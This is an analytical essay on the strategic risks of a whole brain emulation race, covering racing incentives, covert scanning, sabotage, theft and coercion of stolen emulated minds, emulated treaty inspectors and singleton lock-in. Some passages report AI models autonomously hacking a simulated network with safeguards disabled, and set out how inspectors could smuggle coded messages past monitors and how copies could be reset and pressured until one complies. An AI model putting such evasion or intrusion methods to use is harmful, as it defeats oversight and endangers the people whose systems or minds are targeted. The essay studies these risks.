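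Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know who is ahead and by how much. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is complete. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its rival could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.2, where the rival could overtake it only by abandoning safety altogether. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is a third, so the leader's average safety level is also a third.

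The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured e or μ for any real race. The model also leaves out bargaining and punishment, and it assumes that a disaster harms everyone equally, which is only partly true of emulation. If a hurried project produces a mind that doesn't work, the volunteer dies and the project loses its money, but the rival may still win. This gives the project a selfish reason to be careful. A mind that seems to work and later goes wrong while running a weapons system would be much closer to the disaster in the model.

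### What a hurried emulation project would skip

Animal trials would be the easiest step to skip. A careful project would scan and emulate at least one whole mouse before a person, and perhaps several mice and a monkey. Even with a lot of help from advanced AI, the mouse trials would probably take several months, and in Schons's timeline years pass between the mouse and the human. If the leader is only about a year ahead, skipping the trials could decide who wins, which would make the model's μ low and the race dangerous.

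But a project that skipped precautions might finish later. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the modellers discover afterwards that the technicians failed to label an important receptor, they would need another volunteer and another scan, which might take another year. Taking some precautions in emulation is therefore also the fastest way to a working copy, which isn't true of safety in the model.

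The project would have much more reason to skimp on testing the finished mind, because errors in its learning rules might take months to show. Yudkowsky worried about clever emulations that seem nice at first and then all slowly go insane in the same way. If an emulation ran at five times real time, watching it for a subjective year would take about ten weeks. A government that thought its rival was a month behind would be tempted to put the copies to work on weapons after two weeks.

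A hurried project might also cut corners in recruiting volunteers. Few healthy experts would agree to die for a scan that might fail, so the project might pressure soldiers or the terminally ill. Even a willing volunteer can't give proper consent without knowing what happened to earlier volunteers, and a secret project would be reluctant to disclose that.

### Could a state hide the scan?

The 2026 estimate describes a scan that takes one year. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, embed each in a gel that swells it to at least 16 times its width, stain it and photograph it under an optical microscope. The plant would need:

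- about 16,000 microscopes
- $1 billion to $2 billion worth of microscope parts
- 1,500 to 4,000 staff at the peak, counting those who build the microscopes.

These figures are optimistic because they combine the speed of one existing microscope with the sharpness of another, and nobody has built one with both. Using the method as laboratories do today, the same scan would take about 900,000 microscopes.

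The tissue would be easy to hide, since the 6,500 or so blocks in the gel at any time would together fill a large bucket. The 16,000 microscopes would be harder to hide. The world makes only a few hundred research microscopes of the right general kind each year, so that many would be decades of output. A state would have to build its own, which is feasible because they are fairly simple, but the orders for cameras and lasers would be hard to disguise.

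Even compressed a hundredfold, the two zettabytes of images would fill about 670,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. The project could avoid most of this storage by tracing the neurons as it went and deleting the images, but then it couldn't recheck them. Storage on this scale would not reveal the project, because large data centres are common and the owner could say this one was for AI. The 17 megawatts needed to run one emulation would not attract much attention either, so foreign intelligence services would do better to watch for the microscopes than for the computers.

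A state could avoid most of these signs by going slower. Over ten years, the same scan needs about 1,600 microscopes and a few hundred staff, which could fit inside a national brain institute with a plausible medical purpose. But the state would risk losing to a rival that built the larger plant openly.

The Manhattan Project was far bigger, employing about 125,000 people at its peak and building towns for them, yet Harry Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945. By then, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others had been reporting to Soviet intelligence for years. So a state can hide a huge project from most of the world and may still fail to hide it from its main rival. An emulation project would have fewer people to monitor for leaks, but rivals now have satellites and can buy commercial shipping data.

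Missing researchers might reveal a secret program as clearly as missing cameras would. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation. If 50 of them stopped publishing and going to conferences, the others would notice within a year or two.

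Secrecy would be easiest if modelling were the last obstacle, because a breakthrough in the equations would need only a small team and ordinary data centres. Rivals would see almost nothing until the leader started using its emulated brains.

In the race model, this kind of ignorance is safer than knowledge, but in practice governments that don't know tend to guess, and sometimes they guess badly. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own in response. Satellite pictures showed in 1961 that the United States had been ahead. Successful secrecy about emulation could lead to the same kind of mistake, with a project cutting corners to beat a rival that was years behind.

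### Would rivals attack first?

A state that discovered it was losing the race could try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this threat already restrains the race for superintelligence, and call the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state makes a bid for dominance, its rivals can spy on the project, corrupt its work through insiders or hackers, attack its power supply and finally bomb its data centres. No state should therefore expect such a bid to succeed. They want governments to make this deterrence more stable, for example by making clear in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

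Critics of the idea say nobody can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so it is unclear when an attack would be justified. Sabotage might gain only a few months, and the target could retaliate or move its work underground. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a worrying precedent, because Iraq responded with a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Rendall and colleagues' warning about groundless fear also applies, since a state could attack a project that was never going to win.

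A brain scan would be easier to sabotage than an AI project, because an AI company can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy, but a scanning project can't replace burnt brain tissue. A fire that destroyed a tenth of the blocks might ruin the scan and force the project to start again with another person's brain. More subtly, a saboteur could tamper with the stains so that one type of receptor didn't show up, which the modellers might discover only months later. Rivals could also judge the timing fairly well, since the size of the scanning plant indicates how long the scan will take.

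This opportunity would disappear once the scan was finished. The project could then hide copies of the file and be fairly sure that no raid would find them all. Its data centres would still be vulnerable, but it could rebuild them. A rival that intended to stop the project would therefore be under pressure to attack before the scan was finished, when it would know least about whether the emulation would work. This seems more dangerous than the situation Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which a state can keep threatening sabotage for as long as its rival depends on large data centres.

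If modelling came last, rivals would have no plant to attack, so their targets would be people. Hanson mentioned in passing that a leading project might hire assassins to slow its competitors. There are so few specialists at present that killing a dozen could do real damage. But a state that had decided to race would train many more, and knowledge spreads. Assassins killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012 without ending the country's nuclear programme.

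### Who is working on it now?

The field today does not resemble a secret race between states. Schons describes a few hundred researchers spread across separate academic laboratories. Funding specifically for emulation is probably in the tens of millions of dollars a year, while a mouse wiring map alone would cost roughly $1 billion. The most open advocate is a non-profit, the Carboncopies Foundation, whose page *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* lists more than 25 workshops and a dozen collaborations. Among companies, Eon Systems has attracted the most attention, with its virtual fly.

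Much more money goes to projects that sound like emulation but aren't. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers will collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford won't disclose the amount.

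The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the skull. They resolve detail down to about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains around 16,000 neurons. The resulting model may predict how a brain will respond to a film or a memory test, but it won't contain the wiring that makes one person different from another. The project's leaders hope that combining both kinds of scan with records of behaviour will reveal activity in finer detail than either scan can measure. Even if that works, the result would be a predictive model, not a copy of a person. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will even help explain how brains work, as The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports.

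A start-up called Exin has built a similar model of a single mouse. *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how an AI agent chose sights and sounds for the mouse over three nights, predicted its responses and corrected the model after each trial. The agent ran 2,185 trials on the third night. Exin's chief executive said it was still very hard to predict individual responses and responses to new stimuli.

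Governments have spent heavily on neuroscience, but not on emulating human brains. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years, and several of its goals for simulating brains proved harder than its founders expected. The BRAIN Initiative in the United States and the China Brain Project mainly fund research tools, brain maps and work on disease. No state appears to treat human emulation as a strategic race. A secret programme is possible, but its researchers, like everyone else, would not know the rules by which brains learn, and scanning a human brain in one year would strain the world's supply of microscope parts.

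Researchers in the field still normally share their work. The Stanford team plans to release its data and models free to researchers worldwide, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). A government that believed Shulman would probably try to stop its scientists from releasing anything close to a working emulation, so a sudden end to publication would be one of the first signs that a race had begun.

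## Could rivals steal the scans and the software?

A government that stopped its scientists from publishing would still have to worry about spies. A rival's gain from theft would depend on which part of the project it stole, because several are useless on their own.

### What could leak

A rival that stole only the raw scan, the images of one person's brain, could do without a scanning plant, but it would still have to trace the neurons and turn the tracing into a working mind. If scanning had been the last obstacle and the rival already had good models, the images might be all it needed.

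The template is a finished model of the same person, but it won't run without the emulation software, which contains the equations for how each neuron and synapse changes over time. The rival's modellers could still learn from the template which properties of a synapse the leader found worth recording.

A rival that stole the software would get the learning rules. Not knowing these rules has held the field back, and most of them should apply to any human brain. The rival would still need brain scans, but if it already had its own, it might have emulations running within weeks.

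Staff also know things that aren't in the finished code, such as which stains ruin the tissue and which shortcuts make an emulation go mad after a month. An engineer who joined a rival could spare it many failed experiments. Learning only that emulation works wouldn't spare the rival any experiments, but it could persuade a hesitant government to fund them.

| What leaks | Approximate size | Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second | What the thief still needs |
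|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scan, compressed | 20 exabytes | 500 years | tracing, models, software, computers |
| Template | 4 petabytes | 37 days | software, computers, the person's cooperation |
| Emulation software | perhaps 10 gigabytes | 8 seconds | scans or a template, computers |
| Staff know-how | a few conversations | not applicable | its own scans, software and computers |
| News that it works | one sentence | not applicable | everything |

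### How long would a theft take?

The 2026 hardware estimate implies that an unpruned template holds about 3.5 petabytes, or roughly 4 with labels and error checks. The copying time is the size in bits divided by the speed of the line:

(4 × 10^15 bytes × 8) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 3.2 × 10^6 seconds, or 37 days

A 2-terabyte AI model would take 27 minutes to copy over the same line. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, made a similar point in its study of how to protect AI weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. It argued that large files are easier to guard because the owner has more chance of noticing or stopping the copying.

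One of RAND's suggested defences is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building. Some of the experts it interviewed thought such limits very useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits would suit an emulation project better than an AI company, because emulations mostly need to send out text, speech and designs. At 100 megabits a second, copying the template would take ten years, while copying the AI model would take less than two days.

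Moving the template by van would be faster than sending it over either line. It fits on about 134 hard drives of 30 terabytes, which weigh around 100 kilograms in total. Someone with enough access could fill the drives in parallel in a couple of days, but would then need to get them past guards and searches.

A compressed template would also be faster to transfer. At 10 gigabits a second, a template stored at one byte per synapse would take 38 hours, and one distilled to 40 gigabytes would take about half a minute. The compression that lets the leader run more copies would therefore make each copy easier to steal. It would also help a thief run the stolen copy, since a full-sized template needs 20,000 suitable chips close together.

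Know-how is the hardest thing to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain the methods behind an AI system. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough. The study's main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know a complete method. To keep out the most capable states, an organisation might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years to prepare.

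A one-year head start is short, but the project's emulated staff would be unusually easy to isolate. They couldn't travel or meet a foreign agent in person, and deleting a copy after its task would also delete what it had learned. The human scientists who built the first emulation would remain the weak point, because they would already know how they did it.

### A stolen person may refuse to work

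An emulation run from a stolen scan is a person who may object to the theft and to working for the thief, whereas an AI model will usually work for whoever holds its weights and has the computers. In Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), most emulations fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments, although a few let anyone copy and run them. Hanson expected such thefts to provoke great moral outrage. He also thought low wages would remove most of the profit from keeping emulated slaves, but a state that wanted the leader's secrets wouldn't mind running a few copies at a loss.

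The thief might offer the emulation a deal. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015) is a work of fiction about an uploaded man who announced in advance the terms on which any copy of him will work. He must have a reasonable chance of paying off the cost of running him or of being freed, nobody may torture him, and he must be able to contact outsiders. Each copy keeps the bargain partly because whoever runs it can slow or delete it, and partly because a long record of kept promises makes other people more willing to run him. Such a deal might work with an ordinary employer, but a government hiding a theft could hardly let the emulation contact outsiders, so nobody outside would find out whether the government kept its word.

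Threats would work on some people. Threatening deletion would work poorly on someone the leader chose because she accepts being deleted. Threatening pain would work better, but the thief would have trouble telling whether a flawed design was sabotage or an honest mistake. Questioning two copies separately is a weaker check than questioning two different people, because the copies might well invent the same lie.

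The thief's greatest advantage is that it can start each interrogation with a copy freshly restored from the template, which, unlike a human prisoner, remembers no earlier attempts. The thief can therefore try a different approach each time and keep whatever works. Even if a thousand copies had passed the leader's loyalty tests, the true rate of betrayal could still be three in a thousand. If each attempt succeeds at that rate, the thief has an even chance of at least one success after about 230 attempts. On 2026 hardware, 230 interrogations, each lasting eight subjective hours and run at five times real time, would take 15 days and cost about $15 million. After one success, the thief can save the persuaded copy and use it as the new template.

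This arithmetic treats the attempts as independent, but someone who resists one argument will often resist similar ones. The copy may also only pretend to agree. Loyalty tests would give her another reason to hold out. Hanson expects emulations to agree to simulations they can't tell from reality, so that in unusual situations they suspect a test and behave especially loyally. A stolen copy would have good reason to think her captors were her own employers testing her.

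But the thief could exploit that uncertainty too, by pretending that no theft had happened. It controls everything the copy sees and hears, so it could rebuild her office, imitate her colleagues and give her the next problem to solve. A very loyal engineer might then work harder for the thief than a mercenary would. The thief would need to know a lot about the project, and a daily routine with small private jokes would be hard to fake. But if a mistake gave it away, it could correct that mistake in the next attempt.

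Changing the person directly looks much harder. The thief could alter any number in the template, perhaps to imitate a drug that makes her more trusting. But nobody knows which synapses encode her loyalties, and a crude change might destroy the skills the thief wanted.

Template loyalty therefore gives partial protection. It would probably delay a thief by weeks or months, and it might defeat a criminal group that could make only a few attempts. It would not protect the software, because a state that had stolen the software could run it with scans of its own volunteers.

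### Could a project keep a capable state out?

RAND sorted defences for AI weights into five security levels according to the attackers they could probably stop. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies, and Level 5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A leader in brain emulation would need Level 5, because stealing its scans and software would be among its rivals' top priorities.

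In mid-2024 RAND judged that Level 5 was not yet possible. It would require eight independent layers of security and a storage network with no connection to the outside world, and much of the necessary equipment didn't exist. The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. At least one of the most capable AI models of its time had already leaked irretrievably. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in 2026 as a first attempt at detailed requirements for Level 5, but building a working data centre that meets them would take further work.

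A project that kept its emulations for its own use could cut its machines off from the internet, which an AI company serving millions of customers can't easily do. That makes Level 5 more realistic for emulations than for commercial AI, at least while the leader doesn't sell anything.

Attackers have also improved since 2024. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum thread about Eckersley and Sandberg's paper, one participant warned that a capable non-human AI would probably find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulation. There is now some evidence about AI's ability to hack. In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They did so without human help in every completed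 run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

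The test had no security team, which matters a great deal for the theft of a template. A thief who breaks in within hours still has to move 4 petabytes out, and the owner's best defence is to notice that traffic. The test is much stronger evidence that a rival could steal the emulation software, which a thief could copy before anyone looked.

Encryption may also be less dependable than it seemed. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, to which both plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. An emulation project could use those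 standards from the start. But the weaknesses existed before anyone found them, and a rival that copied an encrypted template could keep it until someone found a flaw in the newer standards too.

None of this shows whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in the late 2040s, when human emulation might arrive. Defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and repair their own weaknesses, and by then they may have had twenty years to do it. If advanced AI instead brings emulation within a few years, the first project would have to protect its scans and software with systems much like today's.

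### Is open development safer?

Eckersley and Sandberg linked the danger of brain emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. They asked whether computer owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, that is, whether they can keep other people's programs off their machines in practice.

If rivals can steal the scans and the software, emulation looks comparatively safe, because the number of copies a group can run then depends on the computers it owns or rents. A group without hardware gains little power by stealing the software. Chips are expensive and take time to make, so power shifts slowly enough for others to respond, and a government can find and regulate the largest owners.

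If computing time is easy to steal, a small group with one skilled template could break into a data centre, run more copies there and use them to break into others. Suppose 20 copies can capture enough machines in a month to run 20 more, and the total keeps doubling every month. The group would have 2,000 copies in under seven months without buying a chip. Power would then depend on hacking skill, which can change hands overnight and which rivals can't measure by satellite. On 2026 hardware, the owner of a captured data centre would probably notice and shut it down, but if each copy needed only 15 chips, the thieves could spread out and hide.

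Whether scientists should publish also depends on whether computers are secure. If they are, openness prevents anyone from monopolising the method and lets many outsiders look for mistakes in the software. Governments would also have less to steal and less reason to fear a secret breakthrough. If computers are insecure, publication would give every criminal group a program to run on other people's machines. Eckersley and Sandberg thought some arguments favoured the secure case, and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software.

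The developments of 2026 make that recommendation harder to rely on, but they don't clearly favour secrecy either. If computers are insecure, the leader's secrets will leak anyway, first to the states and gangs that are best at stealing. Secrecy then gives the public and weaker countries the least warning. In that case the choice is between a few dangerous groups having the software and everyone having it, and which is better depends on how many of the others would misuse it.

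A thief has to steal a file only once, but one who relies on captured machines has to avoid eviction every day. Owners might therefore protect their computing time even if they fail to protect their files. In that case, publishing the software would give rivals little, because it would have leaked anyway and hardware would still limit its use. This combination seems the most likely while each emulation needs thousands of chips. Developers could also publish the software without publishing the templates, since publishing a person's template would expose her to everyone who wanted to run her.

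*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objects to openness for a different reason, arguing that partial emulations would give AI developers dangerous capabilities long before anyone emulated a whole person. Secure data centres wouldn't prevent this, because the developers would be using published results on their own machines.

### Would a theft end the monopoly?

Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead. In the third month a rival's spies steal the software and a template, and by the sixth the rival has a cooperative copy running. The leader's monopoly has lasted six months instead of twelve. Its remaining advantage depends on the hardware. If the rival has half as many suitable chips and the leader has meanwhile made its software twice as efficient, the leader can still run four times as many copies as the rival.

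The rival could close part of that gap by stealing again. Software updates are small, so a spy who stayed in place could keep the rival within weeks of the leader, even if the rival's own modellers never understood the code. The rival couldn't steal chip factories this way. A single theft of the software might end the monopoly if both sides were large states with plenty of computers, but it would hardly matter if the rival had only a hundredth of the leader's computers.

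Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb, and it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Stolen emulation software would probably save a rival more time than the bomb designs did, since the rival might already own everything else it needed.

The leader might also not know that it had lost its monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test. A leader that discovered a theft that late could threaten a rival it thought had no emulations, then learn during the crisis that the rival had been running copies of the leader's staff for months.

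## Could emulated officials enforce treaties or create a world government?

If theft or a rival's own research ends the leader's monopoly, at least two states will have emulations, and they will have good reason to fear each other. Shulman argued in his 2010 paper that these states could use copied officials to enforce agreements that human officials can't. Dictators and treaty-makers both depend on people whose loyalty they can't check, so the same officials could also keep a dictator in power.

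### Why dictatorships and treaties fail today

Dictators rely on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Even a dictator whose officials always obey will eventually die. In a draft chapter that Econlib (2005) excerpted, Caplan wrote that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that life in China became much more normal under Deng Xiaoping than under Mao. He asked whether totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature or have just been unlucky, and thought the answer depended on succession. To last, a regime needs heirs as committed as its founder. But while freer countries exist, it also has to expose those heirs to foreign ideas or fall behind, and those ideas weaken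 their commitment.

Arms treaties tend to fail over inspection, because a visitor who can catch cheating can also learn secrets. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections a year a ban on underground nuclear tests would need. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three, so they banned only the kinds of test that each could detect from outside. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme.

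Copies of a vetted template might help with all of these problems. A state could staff its police as well as its army with tested, regularly reset copies. A dying ruler could have his brain scanned, and the saved copy would never age or lose conviction. An emulated inspector could look at everything in a foreign weapons plant and then be reset to forget it.

### Inspectors who forget

Suppose states A and B agree to ban underwater drones that can follow missile submarines, since each is afraid of losing its ability to retaliate. To check the ban, inspectors have to look inside naval shipyards, where both states keep secrets about their own submarines. Under the scheme that Shulman proposed, the inspection of a shipyard in B would go roughly like this:

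1. Each state picks a template from among its own trusted officials.
2. Technicians load one copy from each state into a program whose source code both have examined. The program should prevent anyone from tampering with the copies inside it.
3. The two copies watch the same feeds from cameras and other sensors in the shipyard.
4. Each copy has its own way of alerting the outside world, so B's copy can't silence A's.
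5. All other messages from the team are short and public, which makes it hard to hide a code in them.
6. Afterwards, the technicians restore both copies to states saved before the inspection, and A's inspector loses whatever she learned about B's submarines.

A doesn't have to trust B's copy, because its own copy sees the same evidence. B can let A's copy into places it would never show a foreign officer, because the copy won't remember them.

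On 2026 hardware, one team of two copies would cost about $700 million a year, more than the regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. If prices fell at the historical rate for twenty years, a team would cost under $4 million a year, and two large states could easily afford a thousand of them.

Even short messages can leak information. If inspectors report by choosing one of 16 standard phrases, each report conveys as much information as four yes-or-no answers. It takes 29 such answers to locate a submarine to within one square kilometre in the world's oceans, so A's official could send the position in eight reports if she had memorised a code before technicians saved her template. If the only possible reports were "violation" and "no violation", she would need 29 reports, and the submarine would probably have moved by then. But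 an accusation without details would also give other governments no evidence to check.

### Where inspection could break down

The second step is the weakest. Both states can examine the source code to learn which program should be running, but whoever controls the machine can change what it does. If the computers are in B, B could steal a copy of A's inspector and interrogate her. It could also deceive her with false pictures, because she has no body and knows the shipyard only through the feeds. If the computers are in A, the feeds carry B's secrets abroad.

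A jointly guarded building on neutral ground would be better, but both states would still have to trust the chips. They could take apart a random sample to check for tampering. If someone had altered 1% of the 40,000 chips running the team, a sample of 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If someone had altered only one well-placed chip, the chance of finding it would be below 1%.

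The two states also have to agree on the software. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) discusses "treaty bots", digital minds that rivals build to enforce an agreement. If the rivals build one together, the less skilled party may miss a hidden function the other has planted. The less skilled party could instead build it alone and let the other inspect it, but only if it can build a good enough one. A state that had just caught up by stealing emulation software might not understand the code well enough for either method.

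Bostrom and Shulman add that a state can more easily trust enforcers meant for internal use, because it can vet everyone who develops them. Copied officials would therefore probably help governments control their own people before they helped rival governments trust each other.

B could also build the drones somewhere else. Suppose it has 10,000 workshops that could make them, and joint teams inspect 500 a year at random. The teams have a 5% chance of finding one illegal workshop in a given year and about a 40% chance over ten years. With enough teams they could inspect all 10,000 every year, but they would still miss a tunnel that wasn't on the list. Shulman's teams would be far more intrusive than any arms treaty has been. They would also test every citizen for violations, so that someone who knew about the tunnel would reveal it.

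More inspections also mean more mistakes. If one inspection in a thousand produces a false alarm, 10,000 inspections a year will lead to ten false accusations, any of which might cause a crisis. Emulations have an advantage here because a court could show the same recording to fresh copies from several countries and see whether they agreed.

Detection may still not deter a state that is losing. Say a cheat gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does. Cheating pays unless the chance of detection is greater than:

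G / (G + L)

When the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. But a state that expects to lose its independence without the weapon might value the gain at nine times any penalty, and inspectors would then have to catch it 90% of the time. It could also expel the inspectors, as North Korea did at the end of 2002 before testing a nuclear bomb in 2006. Superorganisms would be even harder to deter, because members who accept deletion don't fear personal punishment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or at the people who created it.

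A more important limit for the first holder of brain emulation is that the team needs emulated officials from both sides, and the laggard has none during the leader's head start. The leader could offer to scan one of the rival's officials, but the rival government couldn't check the software running her emulation. Joint inspection might help rivals stop racing after the monopoly ends, but it would do little to restrain the leader before then.

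### How a singleton could form

Shulman thought many superorganisms could scale up this kind of inspection until they formed a singleton. That would take much more than arms control, because a singleton also controls things like taxes and territory (Bostrom 2005, *What is a Singleton?*).

Bostrom describes how a coalition might grow without force. Its members follow a shared code of favouring one another, and once there are enough of them, outsiders do better by joining. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it expected to be outvoted, and incorruptible inspectors wouldn't have removed that concern.

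Conquest would require the leader to disarm its nuclear rivals or accept their retaliation. Copied officials would be more useful for governing the conquered population. Shulman imagined one copied police officer per resident. At that ratio, policing a country of ten million people on 2026 hardware would take 200 billion H100-equivalents, about 5,000 times the world's stock.

Someone inside the leading state might also seize control of the template. Suppose a plotter needs the help of 100 officers, each of whom has a 5% chance of reporting him. He has about a 0.6% chance of recruiting them all without being reported. If copies of one person hold all 100 posts, he needs only the few people who can choose or alter her template. If there are three of them, each with the same 5% chance of reporting him, his chance rises to 86%. Like a thief with a stolen template, he could also work on a copy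 in private until one version of her agreed, then install that version.

Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise any AI police or army, and that an earlier saved state of a mind be able to approve or veto later changes to it. A government could also use several unrelated templates, so that corrupting one wouldn't give a plotter the whole army. On 2026 hardware the copies could fill at most a few hundred posts, and the human soldiers under them could still refuse orders, as the Alpha unit did. A successful plotter would control only one state, so he would have a singleton only if that state already dominated the others or was itself a world government.

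### What a singleton could prevent

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and he argued that a good one could stop arms races, which are costly even when they don't end in war. It could also prevent one state or small group from using a new technology to take most of the world's resources, and stop competition from shaping people, or their digital successors, in ways that nobody would choose.

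For emulations, the last of these is the most pressing. Shulman worried that competing groups would have to accept risky changes to their software or lose their hardware to groups that did. Suppose each change raises output by 10% but has a 1% chance of altering the copies' values. A group that accepted 20 such changes would be almost seven times as productive as one that refused them all, but there would be an 18% chance that at least one change had altered its values. A singleton could forbid the changes for everyone, so that no group would fall behind by refusing them.

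Shulman gave space colonization as another example. Colonists who spent nearly all their resources on reaching the next star would spread faster than colonists who spent some on living well, and might end up with almost everything. A singleton could prevent this only if it formed before the colonists scattered, because afterwards it couldn't reach them in time.

Bostrom and Shulman also argue that if digital societies have wars and revolutions as often as human ones do, but measured in subjective time, biological people will live through many more of them. Suppose a digital society suffers one violent upheaval every 50 subjective years. At five times real time, that becomes one every ten calendar years, or eight in a human lifetime of 80 years.

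### Caplan's case against world government

Caplan considered a lasting totalitarian world order a catastrophe in its own right. In the published chapter, quoted by Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that one would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he told readers not to lose sleep over this. He thought exaggerated fears of other disasters might lead countries to unite and so bring about something worse. He argued from history that "moderation and inaction are underrated", since many countries that did nothing in particular about poverty grew rich, while some that waged all-out war on it starved.

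*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the risk below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. An overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, says the chance might be low because a regime would first have to conquer much of the world, or capture a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself against every later challenge. Neither percentage is specifically about a world with brain emulation. Emulation would make entrenchment considerably easier because it would help to solve the problem of succession, and Caplan thought anything that did so was the main technological danger. It would help less with conquest, at least while copies were expensive.

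Bostrom accepted much of Caplan's worry. When one country is badly governed, its citizens can leave, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would lack these checks because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could guard against going wrong by keeping a variety of societies within it.

Commenters on Caplan's draft disagreed about whether a constitution would be enough to prevent despotism. One thought that a carefully planned world government with balanced powers would be fairly safe, partly because a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Copied officials might strengthen the first commenter's case, since Shulman noted that they could uphold a liberal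 constitution as faithfully as they could serve a tyranny. But somebody would still have to choose and guard the template for the copies, and a would-be despot could begin by taking control of it.

Caplan's lesson about poverty applies poorly to arms races, because a state that does nothing can't stop its rivals from building weapons. His warning applies much more strongly to inspecting whole populations, because a service that could find every hidden workshop by testing every citizen could also find every dissident. Joint inspection of shipyards and data centres would catch fewer cheats, but it would preserve independent states and the protection they give one another's citizens.

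### Could saved minds make a regime permanent?

In their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could let an institution keep its original goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and gave it the means to defend itself. The report is mainly about designed AI, but its argument also involves saved human minds.

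The first requirement is to preserve the goals, which is easy with digital storage. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its founder's saved state, and each has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If custodians replace lost copies every year, the saved state is lost only if all ten copies fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of that happening in a million years is about one in 100 trillion. The real risk would be much higher, because a software flaw or a corrupt custodian could destroy all ten at once.

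An institution must also apply its founder's goals to situations she never imagined. A written constitution is ambiguous, and judges gradually reinterpret it. An institution with a saved emulation of its founder could run a copy and ask what she meant. It could also compare its officials with their saved originals and replace any who had drifted.

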